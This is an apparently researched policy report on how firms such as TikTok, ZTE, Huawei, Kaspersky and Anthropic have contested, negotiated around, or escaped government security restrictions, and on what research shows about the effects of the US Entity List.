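Lobbying disclosures list amounts and broad topics, but not what anyone said in a meeting or whether a legislator changed position, so they can't show how much influence the spending had. ByteDance's lobbying spending peaked in 2024, but Congress still passed the law against it that year. The threat of a ban probably drove much of the spending, though 2024 was also a busy year for technology bills. Meta and Snap set spending records too, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spent Record Sums on Lobbying Last Year*.

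The filings also leave out appeals to the public, and TikTok made a very large one.

### The calls to Congress

On 7 March 2024, the day a House committee was due to vote on the bill, TikTok showed American users a message warning that Congress was planning a total ban. The app asked for their postcode and offered to call their representative. Thousands of users called, some of them schoolchildren, and some offices turned off their phones. The committee approved the bill that day by 50 to 0, and the full House passed it the following week by more than five to one.

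The bill's supporters said the campaign had proved their point, because a Chinese-owned company had mobilised Americans on a political question within hours. The calls clearly didn't win enough votes to stop the bill, but it's hard to say whether they turned any members against TikTok, because nobody polled the committee beforehand.

TikTok may have had more success before then. Mike Gallagher, the congressman who led the push for the law, later said the effort was largely "dead" until the Hamas attack of October 2023, after which people noticed antisemitic content on the app. Chander (2026), in *How to Make Sense of Trump's TikTok Deal*, adds that Gallagher worried more about propaganda than surveillance. A message urging millions of users to call Congress would have given a legislator with that worry more reason to distrust the app.

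The most valuable convert was Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but came out against a ban on the same day as the calls. Shortly before, he had met Jeff Yass, a large Republican donor whose trading firm, Susquehanna, owned a big stake in ByteDance. Trump said that Yass never mentioned TikTok, and no public evidence contradicts him. Trump also had an electoral reason to change his mind. The Tech Portal's *Oracle-led group to take control of TikTok US operations* (2026) recounts that he joined TikTok in 2024 to reach young voters and promised to "save" it.

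### The shutdown and the orders

On 27 December 2024, President-elect Trump filed a brief with the Supreme Court that supported neither side. He asked the justices to delay the deadline so that he could negotiate a solution, but they upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

President Biden's officials said they would leave enforcement to the next administration. That didn't reassure the app stores and hosting companies, which risked penalties of up to $5,000 for each user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical total was $850 billion.

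TikTok shut itself down on the evening of 18 January, before the law forced its suppliers to stop serving it. It told users that Trump had indicated he would work on bringing it back. The next day he promised an executive order and assured the suppliers that he wouldn't prosecute them, and the app was working again within about 14 hours of the shutdown. Apple and Google were more cautious and kept it out of their stores until mid-February. TikTok lost less than a day of business, and the shutdown gave Trump the chance to take credit for the app's return.

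On his first day in office, 20 January, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause four times:

- in April, to 19 June
- in June, to 17 September
- on 16 September, to 16 December
- on 25 September, to 23 January 2026, in the order that also approved the outline of a sale

The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Trump never certified this. His attorney general, Pam Bondi, told the suppliers in writing that they had broken no law and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them. She relied partly on the president's constitutional powers over national security and foreign affairs.

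Prosecutors may normally choose which cases to bring, but telling a whole group of companies in advance that they may ignore a law is much closer to suspending it, which a president has no general power to do. However, only the attorney general can enforce the TikTok law, and almost nobody had both a reason to sue and an injury a court would recognise. Congress could have objected more forcefully, but many members had lost enthusiasm for a ban.

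### The joint venture

ByteDance signed binding agreements with the buyers in December 2025, according to Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). The deal closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last pause ran out.

| Owner of TikTok USDS Joint Venture | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
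| MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other new investors | About 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Reports that the new consortium owns half of the company count the smaller new investors in that half. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal with China to avoid U.S. ban* lists Michael Dell's family office and Susquehanna among the other shareholders. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, has long supported Trump.

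The joint venture protects American users' data and moderates what they post. Oracle stores the data and checks the source code, much as it would have under Project Texas. The venture also retrains and tests the video recommendation algorithm on American data. But it licenses that algorithm from ByteDance, whose global business still runs advertising, marketing and e-commerce on the American app (Duffy, 2026, *A spin-off deal saved TikTok's US future*). TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the venture's board.

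Whether this satisfies the 2024 law is in dispute. ByteDance's share is just under the 20 per cent limit, so the dispute is about the law's ban on an operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance, including "any cooperation" on operating the recommendation algorithm.

A defender of the deal could argue that a licence isn't cooperation, because ByteDance has no part in the operation if it hands over a copy once and Americans then retrain it and run it themselves. That argument is much weaker if ByteDance supplies updates or helps fix problems, and the public doesn't know enough about the licence to tell whether it does. ByteDance's control of advertising and e-commerce is harder to defend, because these are operations in any ordinary sense of the word.

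Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, told TikTok's US company and Oracle in a May 2026 letter that the deal broke "the spirit, if not the letter" of the law. He doubted that reviewing source code could reveal manipulation of the algorithm, especially if China hid malicious code in an urgent security patch. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, promised a hearing on the algorithm and data security, and admitted that "most of us are not knowledgeable" about how the deal works.

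Their objections may not matter legally. Congress let the president decide what counts as a proper sale, and Trump had already decided that this one did.

ByteDance seems to have bargained reasonably well, given what it kept. Vice President JD Vance valued the American business at $14 billion, while outside estimates ran from $35 billion to $50 billion. Chander points out that the business reportedly took in about $16 billion in 2023 alone, and that a rival group had offered around $20 billion without the algorithm. The $14 billion would seem a terrible price for the whole business, but ByteDance kept a stake, the algorithm and the parts that bring in much of the money.

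China also had to agree, because the export controls it put on recommendation algorithms in 2020 gave it an effective veto over a full sale. The security restriction became one item in a trade negotiation. In April 2025 Trump said a deal had been almost ready until China backed out over his new tariffs, and that China would have approved it quickly in return for a small tariff cut. When the sale closed, he thanked President Xi Jinping.

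### ZTE's settlement

ZTE recovered faster, though it started from a worse position. It had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, some of whom had received their full bonuses. The department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and by 9 May it had stopped its main operations.

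Four days later Trump announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because too many people in China were losing their jobs. He also linked the matter to the two countries' trade talks. In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It also had to replace its board and senior management within 30 days and pay for ten years of outside compliance monitoring by people the department chose. The department lifted the ban in July.

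The ZTE case is an imperfect comparison because the evidence wasn't secret. ZTE had admitted the false statements, so it knew what it had to answer for. New managers and outside monitors were a sensible response to a company that had lied about disciplining its employees.

ZTE's bargain also did not address the suspicion that its equipment could help China spy. The Senate voted in June to restore the ban on supplying ZTE. House and Senate negotiators dropped that provision but kept the section 889 purchasing ban, which Trump signed into law a month after ZTE got its suppliers back.

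### Huawei's lobbying

Huawei spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2019, far more than the year before. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements to tell Americans not to believe everything they heard about it, but neither effort reversed section 889.

Trump was willing to bargain over Huawei as well. After meeting Xi in June 2019, he said that American companies could resume some sales to the company, and the government granted some licences. But officials tightened the restrictions again in 2020. Huawei had few American consumers to speak up for it. Its main American customers were small rural carriers, which mostly asked Congress for money to replace its equipment.

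Huawei's lobbying in Europe created another problem for the company. Belgian prosecutors suspect it of bribing members of the European Parliament, while Huawei says it does not tolerate corruption. Its lobbyists may not enter the buildings of the Parliament or the European Commission, according to NTD's *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology*. This is a serious setback for a company that complains about unseen evidence, because it needs officials to listen to its side.

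### The EU's proposal on high-risk suppliers

Since 2020 the EU has recommended a set of 5G security measures, but governments could choose how far to follow them, and several were slow to act against Huawei. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, which would make some restrictions compulsory. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, see the 5G measures as the start of the same effort.

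Under the Commission's draft, the process would begin with a risk assessment requested by the Commission or at least three member states. Officials would identify a sector's most important digital equipment and the threats to it. The Commission could then name countries that pose a cybersecurity concern and list suppliers they control as high-risk. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the list's publication to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

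The criteria for naming a country were mainly non-technical. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* cites, for example, laws that make companies report software flaws to the state in advance. The Commission could assess most of these criteria from public sources, so the scheme wouldn't need much secret evidence. Li's *China, Huawei Criticize EU Draft Cybersecurity Act Expansion* (2026) reports that Huawei and Chinese officials objected within two days to exclusion without evidence and on non-technical standards.

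China's commerce ministry said on its website that it had sent the Commission formal comments on 17 April. NTD reports that the ministry wanted the entire section on naming countries deleted and warned that China could investigate European companies in return.

Member states had their own objections:

- Germany and Spain wanted to keep decisions about suppliers at national level. They feared Chinese retaliation and higher costs for AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*.
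- Some governments thought the Commission was intruding on national security, which EU law leaves to them. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) notes that Ćapeta's opinion in the Estonian case strengthened this concern.
- Governments also proposed a more flexible deadline that would depend on the risk, the state of the network and the alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

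In late November 2026 the member states dropped the power to name countries. They feared retaliation, according to *ΕΕ* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that relays a report by Politico. The article also notes that the EU and China had just reached a deal on electric cars. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is working on the law, called the decision "completely unacceptable". A spokesperson for China's chamber of commerce in the EU called the decision a constructive step.

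The EU's withdrawal of its plan to designate countries such as China benefited the Chinese government more than Huawei. Kitson (2026) points out in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that the EU could still ban or remove an individual company's equipment. Non-technical risks from foreign states would also still count in the assessments.

Huawei's customers may yet help it more than its own lobbyists do. In a joint letter, associations of telecoms operators, carmakers, cloud companies and electricity distributors asked for a documented risk assessment before any exclusion, and for bans only where milder measures would not be enough. InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) reports that they want restrictions based on a supplier's identity to cover only components that the supplier can still access, update or influence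 after installation. That would exempt simple parts with no connection to their maker, but probably not the software-heavy equipment that Huawei sells. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

### What separates success from failure

Four advantages recur in these cases: many domestic users, investors with access to the president, something to offer that the government wants, and an official who is free to lift or ignore the restriction.

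| Case | Domestic users | Investors with access | Something to trade | Who could give way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 170 million or more | Yes | Trade talks; popularity with young voters | The president | A year's delay and a softer sale |
| ZTE | Buyers of cheap phones | None prominent | Trade talks | Commerce Department | Ban lifted |
| Huawei in the US | Few | None | Trade talks | Congress or Commerce, depending on the measure | Some licences; still restricted |
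| Huawei in the EU | Network operators | None | Freedom from Chinese retaliation | Member states and Parliament | Country label dropped; Huawei still at risk |

Discretion over enforcement probably matters most to whether a firm can undo a restriction. Congress ignored TikTok's users in March 2024, but Trump took them into account in January 2025, although the app's users and investors had changed little. By then, the decision had moved from several hundred legislators to one person who saw an advantage in keeping the app.

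A large user base isn't essential, since ZTE succeeded without one. A government's interest in a trade deal isn't enough, because Trump had that interest in Huawei's case too. Four cases are too few to show how much each advantage contributes, particularly when the same president made the decisive choice in three of them. All three companies were also Chinese, and Beijing did some of their bargaining for them. A firm restricted by its own government would have no foreign state to bargain for it.

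### The cost to the rule

American officials told the courts that TikTok's ownership was a grave danger and offered classified evidence of it. The president then let the app keep running under the same owner for a year while he negotiated. The White House opened a TikTok account in August 2025, months before the sale.

There are at least two possible explanations for this. The evidence may have been weaker than officials suggested, or it may have been strong and Trump accepted the risk in return for other benefits. Someone who had read the classified file might be able to tell which, but everyone else has to guess, and will have more reason to doubt officials the next time they ask for trust on the basis of secret evidence.

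The deal has a reasonable defence. Congress wanted a sale rather than a ban, and ByteDance did give up majority control. A government may also decide to accept a real risk for a while, as Britain did with Huawei. But the deal is least convincing on the algorithm, which worried Gallagher most. And if the government has classified reasons to think the licence is safe, nobody outside can check those either.

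The deal has already weakened a related rule. Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022. In July 2026 government lawyers concluded that the ban no longer applied because TikTok's ownership had changed, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). Techdirt, which always thought the ban was a moral panic, treats this as proof that the original fears were never serious, but a bad or self-interested settlement doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

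When a government trades a restriction away, it also changes how other firms behave. A company that expects the government to enforce a rule has a reason to fix the underlying problem, or at least to sell on time. After the TikTok case, a company with enough users or a powerful friend might sensibly miss the deadline and wait for a better offer. Smaller firms can't do this, even if the undisclosed evidence against them is much weaker.

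## When do firms leave, relocate or build substitutes?

A firm that can neither win in court nor negotiate a way out can leave the market, as Kaspersky left the United States in 2024. It can also move its staff or legal seat to a country that the restricting government trusts more, or sell the affected unit to an owner who is free of the restriction. If the firm has lost a supply rather than a market, it can make the missing part itself or buy it from someone else.

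A firm can make most of these moves without guessing what is in the evidence, which it can't do when offering safeguards. Huawei had to know which chips it could no longer buy, but not why. Relocation is the exception, because a firm that moves to Singapore thinking the government objects to its location wastes its money if the objection is really to its owners.

### Kaspersky's exit

Kaspersky had sold software in the United States since 2005. It first promised to fight the June 2024 ban in court, according to Zero Day's *Kaspersky Lab Closing U.S. Division; Laying Off Workers*, but within a month it was laying off its American staff. It employed fewer than 50 people in the country, so leaving cost it little. The ban also cut off updates for existing customers after 29 September, so Kaspersky could not have kept them for long.

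Kaspersky arranged for those customers to move to UltraAV, an antivirus program from an American company, Pango Group. Kaspersky began emailing them in early September but did not explain how the change would happen, and UltraAV relied on Kaspersky to prepare them, according to Help Net Security's *US-based Kaspersky users startled by unexpected UltraAV installation*. On 19 September a Kaspersky update installed UltraAV on their computers. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* puts the number of machines at nearly one million.

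Some customers were alarmed to find a program they had never downloaded. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called installing it without warning or consent "bananas". Both companies told SecurityWeek that they had emailed every customer with a valid address.

As it left the US market, Kaspersky used its software updates to replace its antivirus program with another on close to a million machines, and some of the owners had no idea it was coming. The switch was useful to people who would otherwise have kept a program that was going out of date. It also confirmed what American officials had warned since 2017, that anyone who controlled the updates could put unwanted software on customers' computers, though it isn't evidence that Russia ever misused them.

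The rest of the business has held up. Kaspersky (2026) reported revenue of about $836 million for 2025, 4 per cent more than in 2024, and said sales to businesses had grown by 16 per cent. If businesses account for more than a quarter of its revenue, its sales to consumers must have fallen. Eugene Kaspersky named the Middle East, Asia-Pacific and Latin America among the growing regions, according to Digital Terminal's *Kaspersky Achieves $836 Million Revenue in 2025 with Strong B2B Momentum*, and the company opened an office in Vietnam. In the Middle East, business sales rose by 23 per cent and consumer sales by 39 per cent, according to Riyadh Daily's *Kaspersky reports 2025 financial results, driving revenue to $836 mln*. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much revenue it gave up in the United States.

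### How Huawei replaced what it lost

Huawei lost suppliers as well as markets. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with American technology. For most Chinese firms on the list, the official policy is to refuse licences by default, though Huawei's suppliers still obtained some. Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones, which made the phones hard to sell outside China.

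Huawei designed its own phone chips but relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. It stockpiled supplies in case the restrictions tightened. In 2019 it spent about 167 billion yuan on chips, components and materials, 73 per cent more than in 2018. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei had about four months to take delivery of chips already in production and rushed to get as many as it could. The stockpile only delayed the shortage, and by July 2021 Huawei was launching its best phones without 5G, although it was a leading developer of the technology.

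In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of more than 30 dealers and other Chinese buyers. Honor had produced roughly a quarter of Huawei's phones. Huawei kept no shares, because the Commerce Department's restriction applied to Honor only while Huawei owned it. Within a year Honor was selling phones with American processors and Google's apps. Some members of Congress wanted the department to restrict Honor too, but Honor kept its suppliers. The sale kept the brand and its dealers in business and brought Huawei some cash, but Huawei still had no advanced chips for its own phones.

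Huawei replaced Android with its own operating system, HarmonyOS. Early versions could run Android apps, but version 5, which came out in 2024, cannot, so developers have to write new apps for it. TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026) reports that more than 36 million devices were running version 5 or 6 by the end of 2025, and that Huawei's store offered over 350,000 apps and services. That many devices is enough to keep developers in China interested, but it is far fewer than the roughly 240 million phones Huawei sold in 2019.

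Chips took longer to replace. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, whose main processor came from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer also on the Entity List. The phone embarrassed American officials, whose restrictions on SMIC were meant to stop it from making chips this advanced. But TSMC had been mass-producing chips of this generation since 2018, and in September 2023 Apple launched a phone with a chip two generations ahead.

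Huawei also makes AI chips, called Ascend. Its 384 SuperPod system combines 384 of them to compete with an Nvidia system that has 72 chips. Using more chips can make up for having worse ones, but it takes much more electricity. Pan and Chen report in *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* that Huawei says it has found customers in the internet, finance and telecoms industries. The substitution has also been incomplete, since analysts who took apart an Ascend processor in 2024 found that TSMC had made part of it.

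### Chip controls hurt Huawei more than network bans

Huawei's revenue peaked at 891 billion yuan in 2020 and fell 29 per cent to 636.8 billion in 2021. Deccan Herald's *China's Huawei Technologies posts 2.2% growth in annual revenue* attributes the fall to the loss of advanced chips and Google's Android. Revenue for 2025 was 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion), according to Fierce Network's *Huawei releases 2025 annual report* (2026), still about 1 per cent below the 2020 peak.

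The chip controls reduced Huawei's revenue much more than the 5G bans did. Between 2020 and 2021, revenue from phones and other consumer devices fell from about 483 billion yuan to 243 billion, which accounted for more than nine-tenths of the company's lost revenue. Part of that fall came from the loss of Honor, but Huawei had sold Honor because of the chip controls. Revenue from network operators, the customers that the 5G bans affected, fell by about 7 per cent, and Huawei's *2021 Annual Report* described this business as stable.

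This comparison probably understates the cost of the network bans. Operators had years to remove equipment they already owned, and the accounts don't record the contracts Huawei would have won in countries that shut it out. Chinese operators were also buying a lot of 5G equipment, which offset some losses abroad. The two kinds of restriction were also linked, since the chip controls led to the British ban. Even so, one year without chips cost Huawei far more than years of campaigning against its network equipment.

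Huawei's recovery has changed its mix of businesses. Huawei was again the top seller of smartphones in China in 2025, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*, but its consumer revenue of 344.5 billion yuan was still nearly 30 per cent below the 2020 level. Newer businesses made up much of the difference. Revenue from the unit that supplies technology to carmakers grew by 72 per cent in 2025, to about 45 billion yuan, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei FY2025*.

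Profit is a poor measure of how well Huawei coped with the restrictions. The company made 113.7 billion yuan in 2021, its worst year for sales, and only 68 billion in 2025. Much of the 2021 profit came from selling businesses, including Honor. Research spending has also become a heavier burden, rising from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 192.3 billion in 2025, more than a fifth of that year's revenue.

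### What happened to other firms on the list

Most firms on the Entity List have done worse than Huawei, which is unusually rich and has its own chip designers and a huge home market. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used data from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 Chinese companies on the list with similar companies that were not. It measured how each group changed after the listings and treated the difference as the effect of being on the list. Revenue fell by 58 per cent relative to the comparison firms, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent.

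Revenue was down by 35 per cent after one year and by 82 per cent after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020, which may have been in a weaker position than those listed later. Such large losses are surprising because the rule restricts what a firm can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and his colleagues suggest that the firms may have made worse products without American parts, or been unable to fill their orders. Customers may also have taken the listing as a sign that the firm was risky to deal with.

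The study found no significant effect on solvency, a firm's ability to pay its debts, and its abstract concludes that listing shrinks firms but does not, on average, put them out of business. However, the sample included only companies that had published at least three years of accounts after being listed, so it left out any that collapsed quickly. Only 149 of the more than 1,200 Chinese organisations on the list had enough data.

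Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, stopped production within months of being listed by the United States in October 2018. Its new factory depended on American equipment, and the suppliers' engineers left after the listing. Unlike Huawei, Jinhua had no stockpile or other businesses to sustain it while it looked for substitutes. Two days after listing Jinhua, the United States charged it with stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American rival. An American judge acquitted it in February 2024, but by then it had lost more than five years in an industry where chips soon become obsolete.

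Firms that survive find other suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) used data on which companies supply each other and found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. Chinese chipmakers, for example, bought more machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales as well.

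The same study found that American suppliers had more trouble replacing their Chinese customers. In the three years after a customer was added to the list, they formed no additional relationships with buyers at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected when the customer was listed, a combined loss of $130 billion. Such losses give suppliers a reason to lobby against the restrictions, although a government may still think they are worth the cost.

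### Whether restrictions make firms more inventive

Some studies seem to support the common claim that American restrictions push Chinese firms to innovate. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that the research intensity of listed Chinese manufacturers rose by 16.58 per cent in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, found that research spending and patent applications both increased.

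Research intensity can be misleading because it is the ratio of research spending to assets. A firm that has assets of 100 million yuan and spends 10 million on research has an intensity of 10 per cent. If it loses a fifth of its assets and spends the same amount, its intensity rises to 12.5 per cent, although it is doing no more research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed firms with similar unlisted ones, using data from 2015 to 2022. They found that assets fell while research spending did not change significantly, and they think this may explain the higher intensity in earlier studies.

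They also found that firms' responses depended on how strictly officials reviewed licences. Where officials judged licences case by case, companies built up inventories, probably in case the rules tightened. Where officials refused licences by default, companies received more money from the Chinese government. An American company restricted by its own government could not count on similar help.

The evidence from patents is gloomier. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, identified 182 sanctioned companies among about 28,000 Chinese firms that file patents. They matched companies sanctioned between 2013 and 2019 with others that had similar patent records. Sanctions reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality, measured by citations from later patents.

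The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without American co-inventors filed no fewer patents, and some estimates suggest they filed more. Companies with the largest stocks of good patents also suffered less. These findings fit Huawei's recovery, but suggest that research partners can be as hard to replace as components.

The studies disagree partly because they cover different years and kinds of firm. Listed firms are likely to be larger and better funded than unlisted ones. Patent counts can also rise because a government rewards patents, whether or not the inventions are good. The evidence that listed firms shrink is much stronger than the evidence that they become more inventive.

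### What an AI developer could move

Several AI companies have already moved to another country, mostly to escape the suspicion attached to China. HeyGen, which makes AI video avatars, began in Shenzhen and now has its headquarters in Los Angeles. It reportedly asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to American investors.

Manus, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as online research, also began in China. In 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark invested in it, and the US Treasury reportedly asked whether the investment broke new limits on funding Chinese AI. Manus then moved its headquarters and some of its engineers to Singapore and laid off much of its Chinese staff. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

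Manus could move quickly because its agent relied on models from other companies, including Anthropic, so it had no large training operation to leave behind. But the Chinese government still treated technology that engineers had developed in China as something it could control after they left.

A company that trains its own leading models would have far more to move, and some of it can't go anywhere:

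- **Staff** can leave, but they need visas and have to want to go. In 2024 Microsoft offered several hundred of its AI and cloud computing staff in China transfers to other countries, and each of them had to decide whether to uproot a family. China has reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. American officials have less power to keep people in the country, but export law can limit what technical information they may share abroad.
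- **Model weights**, the numbers a model learns in training, are the easiest asset to copy and send abroad. Sending them can still be illegal. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It announced in May that it would drop the rule, but a government that ordered a training halt could bring in a similar one at the same time.
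- **Data centres** stay where they are. Building another one takes land, permits and a very large supply of electricity, usually over several years. Renting is faster, but the biggest cloud companies are American and have to obey American law in their foreign data centres too.
- **Chips** are small enough to ship, but the United States requires licences to send the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. It can also restrict chips that never enter America, as it did when it stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei.
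- **Capital** can cross borders, but investors may not want to follow. American investors in a developer that had left to avoid an American security order would risk an investigation of their own.

Building abroad can also attract new restrictions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the United States often sanctioned Chinese supercomputer owners after they announced new machines. China stopped submitting its systems to the main international ranking in 2022, and the paper suggests that owners may have become more secretive to avoid scrutiny. But a developer that wants foreign customers and investors can't easily hide what it is building.

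A firm can easily change its legal domicile, but doing so offers little protection. Kaspersky's holding company was in Britain, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List anyway. ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and TikTok has headquarters in Los Angeles and Singapore, but Congress was concerned with who controlled the company. Kaspersky moved data to Switzerland, which failed to satisfy American officials for much the same reason.

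The firms that coped best, Kaspersky and Huawei, fell back on their home countries and on markets where the United States had less influence. An American developer that relocated after a dispute with the US government would instead be leaving its home market, along with most of its staff, investors and computing suppliers. Another government might offer it electricity and money, but the developer would still need chips that the United States could refuse to license.

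## What happened when an AI developer sued over a security designation?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sued over the designation and won in California but lost in Washington. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from covered contracts.

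Secret evidence mattered much less in the two lawsuits than the government's motive, its powers under two statutes and its failure to give notice. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket, according to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no sealed or classified filings on the Washington docket, and according to Mondaq, the two cases rest on the same record.

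Anthropic still had to sue before it had seen the reasons or evidence for the designation, though none of the evidence seems to have been classified. It received formal notice on 4 March and sued on 9 March. It did not receive the determination behind the notice until 19 March, according to the brief it filed in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

### The contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon later got its own version, Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the version for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military could use it for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block uses it objected to. The Pentagon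 seemed content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

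On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and told all military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

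Within hours, OpenAI, a rival developer, announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a memo to staff reported by The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". The deal supported Hegseth's claim that he had other suppliers, and made it less likely that the Pentagon would have to accept Anthropic's terms. Some OpenAI employees joined Google employees in a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington.

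### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a firm contesting an exclusion under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The other statute has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal court in San Francisco, along with the two social media orders.

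| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Injunction, 26 March | Request to suspend refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims.

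Lin found first that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post. Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had tolerated the two bans for two years. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

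Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply. Like Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, it had suffered reputational damage and lost the right to compete for government work. Notice would have been useful because Michael's memorandum contained a basic technical mistake. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it. Anthropic could have explained this in the emails it was already exchanging with Michael.

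Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later left it out. The government's lawyers then relied on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future model before delivering it.

Third, Lin found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system or secretly add functions to it, and she thought an open argument over contract terms did not fit that description. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while negotiating with the company. The statute also required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but the record contained no discussion of them. The government conceded that no statute let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

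Anthropic lost a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. But it won more than Hesai did, because Lin cancelled the designation instead of leaving it in force while officials corrected their procedure. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude.

### The government's best argument

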